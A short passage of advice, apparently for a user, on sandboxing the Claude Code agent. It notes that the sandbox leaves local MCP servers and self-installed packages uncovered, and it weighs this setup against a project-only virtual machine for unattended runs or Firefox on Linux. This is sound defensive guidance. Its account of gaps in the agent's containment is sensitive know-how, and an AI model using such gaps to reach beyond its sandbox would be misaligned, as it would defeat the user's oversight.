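The sandbox doesn't cover local MCP servers or packages that she installs from her own terminal, so she should install only those she trusts. She should also set Claude Code to stop if the sandbox can't start, though this means the agent sometimes won't run.

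This is enough for a task she supervises. If she wants the agent to run overnight without prompts, a virtual machine that contains only the project is a better choice, even if it takes longer to set up. A virtual machine is also better if she uses Firefox on Linux, where one missing read rule would expose all three sessions.
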